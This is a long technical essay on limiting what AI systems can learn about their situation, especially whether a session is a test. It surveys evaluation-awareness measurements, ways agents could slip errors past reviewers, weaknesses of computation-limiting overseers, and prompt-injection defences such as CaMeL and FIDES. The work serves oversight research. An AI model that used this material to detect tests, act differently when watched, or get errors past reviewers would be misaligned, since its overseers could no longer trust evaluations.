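An agent often performs many tasks in the same situation. Suppose a whole run is either a test or real use, and the agent remembers what it saw in earlier tasks. The chain rule gives the total information it receives:

I(S;C₁,…,Cₙ) = I(S;C₁) + I(S;C₂|C₁) + … + I(S;Cₙ|C₁,…,Cₙ₋₁).

If each term is at most 0.1 bit, the total after n tasks is at most 0.1n bits, and it cannot exceed the entropy of S. The table shows what happens when the agent gets a fresh reading of the same signal with each task.

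| Tasks | Noisy signal: total bits | Noisy signal: runs where the agent ends up over 90% sure | Occasional signal: total bits | Occasional signal: runs where the agent ends up certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 35% | 0.27 | 27% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 62% | 0.65 | 65% |

Three noisy readings that agree make the agent 91% sure, so after three tasks the noisy signal triggers the agent with the 90% threshold more often than the occasional signal does. The limit on the ratio also weakens, because the ratios multiply across readings, and three readings at 2.2 each allow a ratio of about 10.

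To keep the total for ten tasks within 0.1 bit, the designer could allow 0.01 bits per task, which means a signal that is wrong 44% of the time. The designer could instead erase the agent's memory after each task, as Drexler proposes. This may stop the agent from working out that it is in a test, but it does not protect a client's identity from someone who combines the outputs of all ten tasks.

Information adds up this way only if the fact stays the same across tasks. If each task is independently either a test or real use, what the agent learned about the last task does not help it judge the next.

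### Harmless items that combine

Suppose a company sends odd-numbered test tasks to server A and even-numbered ones to server B, and does the reverse for real tasks. Odd and even numbers are equally common. The task number says nothing about whether the task is a test, and neither does the server's name, but anyone who has both knows for certain. This works like the two coins in the first section, except that both items now arrive in the context. S is the exclusive-or of two fair bits, B₁ and B₂, meaning that it is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The chain rule gives

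I(S;B₁,B₂) = I(S;B₁) + I(S;B₂|B₁) = 0 + 1.

A filter that checks each item separately would pass both. It measures I(S;B₂), which is zero, when it needs to measure I(S;B₂|B₁).

Checking the likelihood ratio of each item would not help, since each has a ratio of 1. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) shows that differential privacy does protect against a reader with arbitrary other information, but that protection depends on random noise that the reader cannot see. In the server example, the task number serves as the noise, and the system can read it.

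Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested a similar problem with language models. They split private facts among several agents so that no single agent could reveal one. For example, one agent knew customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. An attacking model with a correct plan of what to ask questioned the agents and combined their answers. When the defending agents only reasoned step by step, the attacker succeeded in more than 60% of the sensitive cases.

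Patil and colleagues then tried two defences. Agents that reasoned about what the questioner might be trying to learn blocked 89% to 97% of sensitive questions, but harmless tasks succeeded only 53% to 62% of the time. Agents that pooled their records of earlier questions, and let any agent veto an answer, blocked 86% to 90%, and harmless tasks succeeded 66% to 70% of the time. The pooled records helped because they let each agent judge a new answer together with those already given. A designer who filters an AI system's context needs a similar record of what the system has already received.

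Separate budgets for each agent also fail when agents work in sequence. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, give each agent a budget for its own secret and derive an upper bound on what the final output reveals about all the secrets. The bound roughly doubles with each added agent, so three agents with budgets of 0.1 bits each could leak up to 0.7 bits.

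Even that limit can fail if the agents share other inputs. Suppose the first agent scrambles a secret bit with a random key, and the second agent also has the key. The first agent's output carries zero bits about the secret, but the second agent can unscramble it and pass it on. Every agent meets a budget of zero for its own secret, but the final output still reveals one full bit. If the agents' other inputs are unrelated to each other and to the secrets, the total leak is at most the sum of the individual leaks. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes this combined disclosure as the kind that step-by-step controls address least.

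### Counting only what the reader can use

All these measures assume a reader who can extract everything a signal contains. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead measure what a limited reader can extract. The designer picks a class V of prediction methods that the reader could use. H_V(S) is the lowest average value of log₂ (1/probability given to the truth) that any method in V achieves without seeing the context, and H_V(S|C) is the lowest it achieves with the context. Usable information is the difference:

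I_V(C→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|C).

If V contains every possible method, this equals mutual information. With a smaller V, it can be far lower. For example, an encrypted message may completely determine the original text, yet contain almost no usable information for a reader who cannot decrypt it. In the server example, a reader that can only add up the evidence from each item separately gets zero usable bits, while one that can compare the two items gets one bit.

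*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version that scores individual cases, which could help a designer find the contexts that reveal the most. The score is negative when a model would have predicted better by ignoring the input.

Usable information is easier to estimate from samples than mutual information, and it avoids penalising a designer for clues that the current system cannot use. But it does not obey the data-processing inequality, because computation can create usable information. A system that runs a decoding program, or gets a summary from a stronger model, can extract more from the same context than it could without that help.

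The result also depends on how well the designer knows the reader. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a linear probe, a very simple reader, could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of all six models, with scores above 0.7. These scores set a minimum on what the activations reveal, and a more capable reader might find more.

As V grows, H_V(S|C) never rises. If the reader already knows how common tests are, its usable information therefore never falls. The same context may meet the budget for one model but exceed it for the next model, or for the same model with a new tool. A designer can use usable information to estimate what a particular system is likely to notice today. To set a limit that still holds after upgrades, the designer also needs to count the clues that today's system misses.

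## What the system already knows or can work out

Even if its context is well filtered, a system may know S from its training, or may work it out by calculation or by combining what it learned in training with what it reads.

### Facts that never vary

Suppose one company trained every copy of a system, and let S be the name of that company. S has the same value in every session, so its entropy is zero. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so I(S;C) is zero for any context C, and even a context that opens by naming the company fits within a budget of zero bits.

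The weights probably contain the name too, since the training text likely includes articles about the company and its products. The fuller bound from the first section, I(S;C) + I(S;W|C), doesn't measure this either, because both terms are zero when S cannot vary.

The inequalities still hold in such cases, but they give no protection. Suppose the reviewers who check 99 of 100 files always skip the change log instead of a random file, and the agent learned this in training. It puts its error in the change log and they miss it every time, yet its actions carry zero bits about which file they skip, because the skipped file never changes. The ceiling on harm, V(κ), is therefore already 100% when κ is zero.

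A designer could get round this by pretending that the fact varies. If ten companies are treated as equally likely to have trained the system, S has an entropy of 3.3 bits, and a context that names the company reveals all 3.3. A filter based on this distribution would at least remove the name from the context, but it would not show what the weights contain about the company. To find that out, the designer would have to know how the weights would have differed if another company had trained the system.

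An easier test is to ask the system who trained it, with nothing else in its context. If it gives the right company a probability of 90%, telling it the answer adds only 0.15 bits of information, compared with 3.3 bits for a system that has no idea and gives that company 10%. A wrong answer is weaker evidence of what the system knows, because it may have learned the fact but not produce it when asked this way, or it may not answer honestly.

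Where possible, the designer should make the fact actually vary. If reviewers randomly choose which file to skip in each session, the choice creates 6.6 bits of uncertainty, and the system can't have learned it in training because it is made afterward. But some facts can't be randomized, such as who trained the system or whether AI companies test their models.

### Conclusions that no document states

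Deleting every statement of a fact from the training text may not stop a model from learning it, because the model can piece the fact together from other documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) studies this ability and calls it inductive out-of-context reasoning. "Out of context" means that the evidence is in the training data rather than the prompt.

In the experiments, the researchers start with a fact and generate documents that depend on it without stating it. They train an existing model further on these documents, then ask it questions of a different kind, which it can answer well only if it has learned the fact.

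In one task, the hidden fact is the identity of a place called "City 50337". The documents give only its distances from other cities, and the test questions cover things like the typical food there. Other questions require the model to state a hidden fact directly, for example by writing out the code of a function.

The models often succeeded, but unreliably, especially when a small model had to learn something complicated. A filter that searched the documents for the city's name would have found nothing, even though distances can be enough to identify a city. Two exact distances usually leave only two possible places on the globe, and a third determines which is correct.

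*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines inference in the other direction, where a model uses facts from earlier training data to explain data it is given later. For example, a model trained on a description of a laboratory's test format might recognise the format when it appeared. The paper discusses a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that models can describe behaviour they have been trained to show. It also discusses a 2023 finding by Berglund and colleagues that models absorb more from a source that fits their other training data than from one that conflicts with it. A developer who plants false documents to hide a fact therefore can't assume that the model will treat them as true.

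In these experiments, the researchers chose the hidden facts and trained the models on material built around those facts. The results show that models can draw such conclusions, but they don't show how often ordinary training leads a model to conclusions about its own situation.

Drexler's plan to teach each specialist from audited material faces the same difficulty. Some limits on inference are clear, such as the limit on guessing a vocabulary. But Drexler concedes that, for informal knowledge of the world, how much a system could infer "may be extraordinarily hard to judge".

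For example, a designer may remove the date from every document but leave in a log file that contains a program's version number. A model that has learned when each version came out can then estimate how recent the log is. The sales tax rate on an invoice can similarly narrow down the country.

Drexler suggests two ways to leave less room for inference. Developers could distil a specialist a second time after teaching it, so that it keeps its skill but can no longer learn. They could also restrict its inputs and outputs to fixed technical formats, such as equations or engineering specifications. Both might suit a system that designs aircraft parts, but they wouldn't suit a general assistant, which has to read whatever its users send.

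### Filtering the training data

Even if nobody can predict how much a model will infer, developers can remove a topic from the training text, train a model on the rest and test what it knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biological knowledge that might help someone make a weapon. They wanted a publicly downloadable model that would stay ignorant of this knowledge even if someone trained it further.

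The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from a general collection of text, and the last 50 billion included more specialised and instructional material.

The filter used key terms that a language model had listed from 24,453 biology documents. It flagged any training document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. A strict version removed every flagged document. A milder version did the same in the first phase, but in the second it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which removed about half of them. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training.

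The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the biology test, in which a model judges each possible answer separately. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and subjects outside biology.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering the training text with circuit breaking, which leaves the text alone and disrupts the model's internal processing of the unwanted topic after training.

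| What the model then receives | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on unrelated text | Stays ignorant | Knowledge soon returns |
| Further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of biology | Resists far longer | Knowledge returns much sooner |
| A passage in the prompt that contains the answer | Answers well | Mostly fails to answer |
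| Both further training on the biology and the passage | Answers well | Answers well |

The third row matters most for an information budget. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave them to the models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. They lacked the facts but could still understand them, so a search tool could restore what the filter had removed.

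Filtering can still help a designer who also controls the context, because a system without the facts in its weights has to get them from somewhere the designer can monitor. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give a filtered model access to a database of sensitive material only when the model is working for trusted users.

Their work also shows that a test can easily overstate what a model knows. On the original four-option biology test, always picking the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also added false biology documents to the training text, but this did not reliably reduce what the filtered models knew and often raised their scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language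 to exploit hints in the questions.

Facts about AI testing would probably be harder to filter out. The biology filter relied on technical terms that most documents do not contain, but news reports, novels and laws all mention that companies test AI systems. A model could also guess this from what it knows about how companies test cars and medicines. A filter is more likely to work on arbitrary details, such as the wording of a particular test or the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm. Those are also the details that supporters of filtering most want to withhold.

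### Recognising a test

Of the things models can work out, researchers have most directly measured whether they can tell that a session is a test. Needham and colleagues built the benchmark mentioned in the last section, which contains 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to *EvalDetectBench*, they asked every model the same five questions, chosen for how well they worked on GPT-4.1. A model might therefore have scored badly because the questions did not suit it.

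*EvalDetectBench* instead looks for the questions that work best for each model, from a list of 20. Some ask directly whether the transcript comes from a test. Others are indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone in the real world. The benchmark has 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. In each of the three families of commercial models, the newest model scored highest. If tests and real use are equally likely, a score of 0.89 requires more than 0.2 bits of information about S, which is over twice the 0.1-bit budget used earlier.

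The models responded partly to writing style. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like the real transcripts seemed, and every judge found those written by a Claude model more like real use. A designer who compares tests and real sessions written by different models may therefore be measuring a difference between those models.

The researchers treat these scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice unasked, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

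Either the task itself or its surroundings, such as an implausible user or a fake-looking error message, can reveal that a transcript is a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources of clues in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They had a language model summarise each task in logs of their own staff's work with the coding assistant Claude Code. They then ran the same tasks in a simulation, with another model playing the user and producing the results of commands.

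Most of the models tested did worse than chance at picking out the simulated transcript when shown it side by side with a real one, and the best was right 62% of the time. The researchers also used the simulation for tasks that gave a model the chance to sabotage safety research, but the models still judged these transcripts more test-like than real ones.

Even when a good simulation removes most of the clues in the surroundings, the task itself can therefore still reveal that it is a test. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, because many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that people rarely give to models. If real users did give models the same tasks, a model would be about as likely to suspect a test in real use as in the test itself, so the test could still be a fair guide to its behaviour.

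Models sometimes write, without being asked, that they may be in a test. In the sabotage study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 26.5% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 12.7% without it and 17.1% with it.

Such remarks are a poor measure of what a model has recognised. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined 3,000 outputs from each of six models and found few of these remarks, even though the models' internal activations separated tests from real use. Some separation existed before developers trained the models to follow instructions, and it grew considerably during the first stage of that training.

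Reports on the newest commercial models give similar evidence. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests. The company also looks for a broader habit it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it.

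Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz adds that the earlier model was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without saying so. Percentages for different models come from different tests, so they do not measure a trend, but OpenAI's comparison of its own two models suggests an increase.

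### Limiting what an agent computes

A system can also learn by calculating. The millionth digit of π never varies, so it has no entropy, but nobody knows it without computing it or looking it up. Information that an agent gains by computing rather than by observing is called logical information.

Mutual information treats all such results as known from the start. This makes it a cautious measure for facts that vary from session to session, such as the encrypted message in the last section. But it doesn't help with questions such as "How would this reviewer respond to this plan?" if the answer follows from things the system already knows. A powerful enough system might learn to predict a person by reasoning at length about a fairly short conversation.

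One proposal would therefore limit computation directly. For example, an agent might have to design a medical treatment and submit its plans to a human reviewer, who approves or rejects them. The agent is simple and needs an overseer's permission for every substantial computation. The overseer is a program that predicts at least as well as the agent. It estimates how much better it could predict the reviewer if it knew the computation's result. If the improvement is large, it blocks the computation. Otherwise the computation runs, and the result goes into a store that both the agent and the overseer can read.

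The argument for safety is that an agent would have to predict the reviewer well before it could manipulate the reviewer. If the agent could make those predictions from the store, so could the overseer, which is the better predictor. But the overseer has refused every result that would have made such predictions possible. Disguising a forbidden computation would not help the agent, because the overseer judges a result only by how much it helps with prediction.

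The proposal lists many of its own weaknesses, and several concern the overseer. An approved computation might itself be a powerful agent, which could search for a result that the overseer wrongly considers harmless. Refusals also reveal information, because the agent can infer from each one that the computation would have helped to predict the reviewer. If the overseer can already predict the reviewer perfectly, no result improves its predictions, so it approves everything.

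The store becomes a problem as it grows because the overseer needs more time to read it. With more time to think, the overseer may also be able to use old results it had learned nothing from before, and by then the agent has those results too.

Observation and computation can also substitute for each other. An agent with a lot of data about how people behave may need very little computation to find a way to manipulate them, and one with a lot of computing power may need very little data. A limit on one therefore needs a matching limit on the other. The agent might also get around a ban on a calculation by reading the answer off another computer's screen.

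Even choosing what to measure is difficult. Suppose the reviewer is equally likely to say "yes" or "no", and gives one of four equally likely reasons with each "no". The entropy of the response is two bits. If the agent works out that the answer will be "no" but not why, four equally likely responses remain, and the entropy is still two bits. An overseer that only compared the entropy before and after would see no change, although the agent has learned enough to drop this plan and try another.

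The limit also blocks useful work. A faster method for solving equations helps with medicine, but it may also help with predicting people. More seriously, a good treatment plan is one the reviewer is likely to approve, so finding one reveals something about the reviewer. An overseer that allowed nothing informative about the reviewer would have to forbid the search for a good plan. Christiano raised a similar objection to hiding information about humans.

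### What reasoning cannot supply

In reply to some of these worries, those who favour keeping AI systems ignorant of their situation argue that a system cannot work out by intelligence alone who is watching it, or where and when it is running, because these facts could have been otherwise. Critics share Christiano's worry about systems that keep getting smarter, and add that a plan that relies on fooling one may fail suddenly and without warning. Supporters respond that keeping a system ignorant is different from fooling it.

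The reply is exactly right when the fact is independent of the weights and the context taken together. The system's posterior then equals its prior, however long it thinks. An example is a password of 50 random bits, drawn after training and never shown to the system.

The password must actually be drawn at random, though. Suppose a program generates it from the time of day in whole seconds. A day has only 86,400 seconds, so the password has at most 16.4 bits of entropy, even though it is 50 bits long. A system that knows how the program works can list every candidate. This reasoning creates no new information, but it shows that the system was missing at most 16.4 bits rather than 50.

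Most facts about a session lie between a random password and a fact that never changes. Suppose one of the contractor's invoices is in Swiss francs, and the system knows that only the two smallest of the four clients, with an eighth of the work each, are Swiss. The uncertainty about the client falls from 1.75 bits to one bit. If nothing else distinguishes the two, even a cleverer system will do no better than chance at choosing between them. But a cleverer system is more likely to notice another clue, such as a habit in how one client's programmers name their variables.

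Whether a session is a test can be almost as hard for the system to work out as a fact set at random. If developers draw tasks at random from real use and rerun them in a faithful simulation, the system has little evidence to reason from. The simulated coding tasks of Souly and colleagues show that this is feasible for ordinary work, at least with the models they tested. It does not work when the test involves something real users almost never ask for, because the request itself is evidence of a test.

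## Enforcing a budget on a learned agent

A designer who has chosen a fact, a measure and a limit still has to hold a trained system to that limit. The designer can restrict what goes into the system, train it to use less of its input, or measure how much it has picked up.

### Narrowing the input

A form with ten fields and four options in each has about a million possible completions, so a completed form carries at most 20 bits. Free text can carry far more. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries up to 16.6 bits, so 1,000 tokens carry up to about 16,600 bits.

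Such caps protect long secrets. A message with M possible values can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most M, so the form can raise the chance of guessing a 50-bit password from 1 in 2⁵⁰ to at most 1 in 2³⁰, about one in a billion. The text could hold more than 300 such passwords.

Neither cap protects a short secret. Whether a session is a test is at most one bit, so a single field can reveal it. But a designer can at least check the form by counting how often each of its 40 options, and each of the 720 pairs of options from different fields, appears in tests and in real sessions. A clue spread over three or more fields would escape this check. Free text allows too many combinations for even this count.

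Forms also rule out most of the work people want from a general assistant, so operators usually keep the free text and remove parts of it. If the redaction software has access only to the text, its output is a garbling of the original and cannot carry more information about S, but it may carry nearly as much. Suppose a tool replaces every letter of the client's name with an X, and the names of the contractor's four clients have 4, 9, 9 and 12 letters. The number of Xs then identifies the largest client and one of the smallest. It still carries 1.4 of the original 1.75 bits, while a fixed-length placeholder would carry none.

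Redaction can also create a clue. If developers run the filter only on tests, the system can tell from any placeholder that it is in a test. They have to run the filter on real sessions as well, including sessions that contain nothing that needs hiding.

A memory reset limits how long clues can accumulate, provided it clears saved notes and cached results as well as the visible context. An operator who wants some continuity could let the system keep a note of fixed size. A note of k bits can carry at most k bits of information from all earlier sessions combined. This protects only long secrets, because one bit is enough to record that the sessions are tests.

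### Letting an agent use data it cannot see

Sometimes an agent has to handle information that it does not need to know. For example, the contractor's assistant may have to email the repaired program to the client. Information-flow control, an older technique from computer security, can make this possible by attaching labels to data and checking them before the data go anywhere.

Researchers adapted it to language-model agents mainly to stop prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent obeys them. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced one such system, CaMeL, in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the task, without seeing any untrusted documents. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from those documents. The software that runs the program records where each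 value came from and who may read it, and checks these records at every tool call.

In the contractor's case, the first model could write a program that looks up the client's address and sends the file there. The address would stay in a variable, so the model that plans the work would never learn whose it was.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar system called FIDES. It labels each item by how confidential it is and whether its source is trusted, and combines the labels when data are combined. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Carl. FIDES hides an item from the planning model, by storing it in a variable, only if seeing it would restrict what the model may do next. In the experiments it hid untrusted data but not confidential data,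 so a designer with an information budget would have to add a rule for anything that reveals S.

FIDES guarantees that labelled data do not flow directly to a forbidden destination, but it does not cover side channels such as timing or what the agent's choices reveal. Suppose an agent reads a patient's test result and then books either a cancer specialist or a routine check-up. Neither booking contains the result, but anyone who sees the booking can guess it. Costa and colleagues explain that blocking this kind of leak would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

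Labels leave another gap in an information budget because they protect only the data that somebody thought to label. A client's name may be hidden in a variable while the planning model still reads the currency and the language of the comments, which nobody labelled. The software itself can also have flaws. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) builds a formal language for such agents, with an interpreter verified to be correct, and reports holes in CaMeL's defences. It also finds that some classes of task are possible only with weaker protection.

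### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured how this protection affects task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. They ran GPT-4o on the tasks both with and without planted instructions. The completion rates below are averages over the four settings for runs without planted instructions.

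| Agent | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 50% | 0 |

In many of the failures, the checks worked as intended. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks forbid when the file is untrusted. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or fetched data it did not need. A stronger model makes fewer of these mistakes. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1.

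CaMeL may sacrifice less performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping "comparable task performance", and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

Newer systems still lose some ability to complete tasks. *SPA* (2026) applies flow control to agents that keep working across many requests. In its tests on single requests, switching on the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. No attack succeeded in 949 runs with the checks on, but only four had succeeded without them. Most of the additional failures occurred because the agent needed to pass untrusted data to a tool that accepted only trusted data.

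An agent loses less performance if it can recover after a refusal. *APPA* (2026) gives a blocked agent a plan for reaching its goal in a permitted way. Without these plans, task completion on one benchmark fell to 35%, though no attacks succeeded. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that performance losses grow with the number of tool calls a task needs, and that giving the sensitive tools to a few specific agents reduces these losses.

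*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) roughly estimates that FIDES also cost between a third and four-fifths more to run with GPT-4o than a simple agent with the same kind of checks.

A cruder restriction is to cut a whole channel. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the decision followed a series of incidents, and *Rogue AI threat* (IANS, 2026) gives the company's reasons as the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Frontier training was running this way by November 18, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. The restriction is meant to contain the models, and nobody has stated it in bits. It stops a model in training from looking up who is training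 it, but it doesn't remove what the model has already learned from text.

### Training a bottleneck

Instead of editing the input, developers can build a narrow channel into the network. The network turns its context C into an internal signal Z, with some random noise, and chooses its action from Z alone. Apart from anything the weights add,

I(S;A) ≤ I(S;Z) ≤ I(C;Z),

so a limit on I(C;Z) limits what the actions can depend on, whatever S is.

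During training, developers need a number they can calculate. Let p(z|c) be the probability of signal z in context c, and p(z) its probability averaged over all contexts. Then

I(C;Z) = Σ p(c) D(p(z|c) ‖ p(z)),

where D is the divergence used earlier to compare an informed agent with a blind one. The network determines p(z|c), but to calculate p(z) the developers would have to average over every context the system might meet. They therefore replace it with a fixed reference distribution q(z) of their own choosing. Since

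log [p(z|c)/q(z)] = log [p(z|c)/p(z)] + log [p(z)/q(z)],

averaging both sides gives

Σ p(c) D(p(z|c) ‖ q(z)) = I(C;Z) + D(p(z) ‖ q(z)).

The last term cannot be negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on I(C;Z), called the variational bound. The bound is exact when the reference matches the real average.

Suppose the context is a yes/no fact with even odds, and the network sends +1 for yes and −1 for no, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The reference is a standard normal distribution. A signal centred on m has a divergence from the reference of m²/2 nats, which here is half a nat, or 0.72 bits. The signal carries only 0.49 bits. The bound is too high because the signals cluster around +1 and −1, while the reference has a single peak at zero.

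Developers multiply this divergence by a weight and subtract the result, as a penalty, from the reward that the network learns to maximise. The network then keeps information only if doing so raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty.

### Experiments with trained bottlenecks

*InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) used the penalty to limit how much an agent's actions reveal about its goal. At the start of each episode the agent receives a goal, such as the location of an object. A network combines the goal with the agent's current view of its surroundings to produce a noisy signal, and a second network chooses the action from the signal and the view. The penalty applies only to information about the goal, so the agent can use its view of the surroundings without penalty.

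The aim was to teach habits that work for many goals. In one task the agent starts in the middle of nine connected rooms and has to find an object in one of the outer ones. Goyal and colleagues trained it on small rooms and tested it on larger ones:

| Agent | Success in larger rooms | Success in the largest rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 56% | 36% |
| Same network as InfoBot, no penalty | 44% | 24% |
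| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |

The middle row shows that the penalty caused the improvement, since the network without it did worse than the standard agent. InfoBot learned to stay near the centre of each room and go straight from door to door, and it used information about the goal mainly at junctions. After training on a 6 × 6 grid in a maze resembling Pac-Man, it reached the goal in 64% of trials on an 11 × 11 grid, compared with 47% for the best of the other methods.

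*Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) penalizes an agent for the information it takes in from its observations. The agent learns to predict its next internal signal from the last one and its own action. This prediction serves as the reference distribution, so the penalty applies only to information the agent failed to predict. The agent can use fewer bits by predicting better or by staying in situations that are easy to predict.

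With a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, a simulated walking robot scored 3,562. A version with a conventional memory network and the same limit scored 1,978, and versions that compressed each observation separately scored about 530. In a driving simulation, agents on tight limits overtook fewer cars and kept a longer distance from the car in front, because driving close to other cars takes more information. The agents also coped better when researchers removed some observations or tampered with them.

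Eysenbach and colleagues prove a result similar to the comparison between sighted and blind controllers. If an agent takes in at most C nats over an episode, then running it on its own predictions instead of observations reduces its expected return by at most R√(C/2), where R is the highest possible return. With a limit of 0.02 nats, the loss is at most 10% of R. But once C reaches 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, the bound no longer rules out losing the entire return, and an agent that takes in 0.3 bits per observation reaches that level in ten observations.

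Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022), in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, trained an agent whose objective they took directly from Sims's theory. The agent plays a manager who sets wages, and it is penalized for the information it uses about its employees, at a separate rate for each kind of information. When the penalty on information about output was high, the pay gap between more and less able employees closed. When the penalty on information about effort was high, employees worked harder for almost no extra pay. Penalizing the manager's use of one kind of information can therefore change everyone's behavior, including that of the employees, who are not penalized.

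### Why the formula fits, and when it may stop

Agents trained this way are the closest thing in machine learning to the agents of rational inattention, because the price of information is part of what they maximise. Take a single decision and a penalty on the action itself. The agent maximises its payoff minus λ ln [P(a|c)/q(a)], and the derivation given earlier for Matějka and McKay's formula leads to

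P(a|c) = q(a) exp(u(a,c)/λ) / Σ_b q(b) exp(u(b,c)/λ).

The only difference is that the developers' reference q(a) replaces the agent's habits P(a). *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) removes this difference by adapting the reference to the agent's average behaviour during training. The method was competitive with others of its time on simulated control tasks. When a task has many steps, the long-run value of each action replaces u(a,c).

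This agreement with the theory is partly bad news for a designer who wants to keep S out, because the agent drops the information that is worth least to it, and S may be worth a lot. Suppose the context contains two unrelated yes/no facts. One concerns the task, and acting on it correctly earns 1. The other is whether the session is a test, and acting on that correctly earns 2. With the earlier penalty of 0.48 per nat, the agent takes in 0.50 bits about the task and 0.89 bits about whether the session is a test.

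Even with a limit on each observation, information also adds up over time. At 0.3 bits each, four observations can carry 1.2 bits, which is enough for the one bit that reveals a test. In the design of Eysenbach and colleagues, that bit would use little of the budget after the first time, because the agent can easily predict a fact that never changes once it has learned it.

The designer could instead penalize information about S separately, as Goyal and colleagues do for the goal and Mu and colleagues do for each channel. Those items are easy to isolate because the agents receive them through separate inputs. Clues that a session is a test are harder to isolate because they are scattered through the same text as the task.

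The fit with the formula also depends on the contexts used in training, because the penalty on information applies only during training. The resulting network is fixed, and it was trained to limit information only on the contexts it saw. In the example with the +1 and −1 signals, an unfamiliar context might produce a signal centred on 10, whose divergence from the reference is 50 nats, or 72 bits. Even if one training context in a million had done this, it would have added less than a ten-thousandth of a bit to the average.

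Developers can prevent this with a hard limit. They fix the noise at a standard deviation of 1 and clip each number in the signal to between −1 and +1 before adding the noise. Each number can then carry at most half a bit, whatever the distribution of contexts, so a signal of 50 numbers carries at most 25 bits. This limit still holds outside the training distribution, but it leaves ample room for a one-bit fact.

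None of these experiments was designed to hide an agent's situation from it. The agents were small and learned one kind of task, whereas a language model has to use details from anywhere in a long text. A channel narrow enough to exclude every clue about S would probably also exclude much of the information the model needs for its task.

### What a sample can certify

Suppose developers measure how much information reaches the system without restricting it. They have a sample of N sessions and want a statement about mutual information that holds with high confidence, without assuming anything about the distribution.

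McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on lower bounds calculated from samples. If a method's lower bounds are correct at least 99% of the time for every distribution, then with N ≥ 50 samples the bound it gives will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, however high the true mutual information is. For a million samples, that is 47 bits. Developers would need about 10¹⁴⁹ samples to certify a lower bound of 1,000 bits. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) describes the required sample size as exponential in the mutual information.

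A small sample cannot distinguish a very large set of possibilities from an infinite one. Suppose 1,000 draws all give different values. The source might have an endless supply of values, or it might have only 100 million equally likely ones, in which case 1,000 draws would still contain no repeat 99.5% of the time. The second source has an entropy of only 26.6 bits. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so a method that has to be right about both sources cannot report more than 26.6 bits for either.

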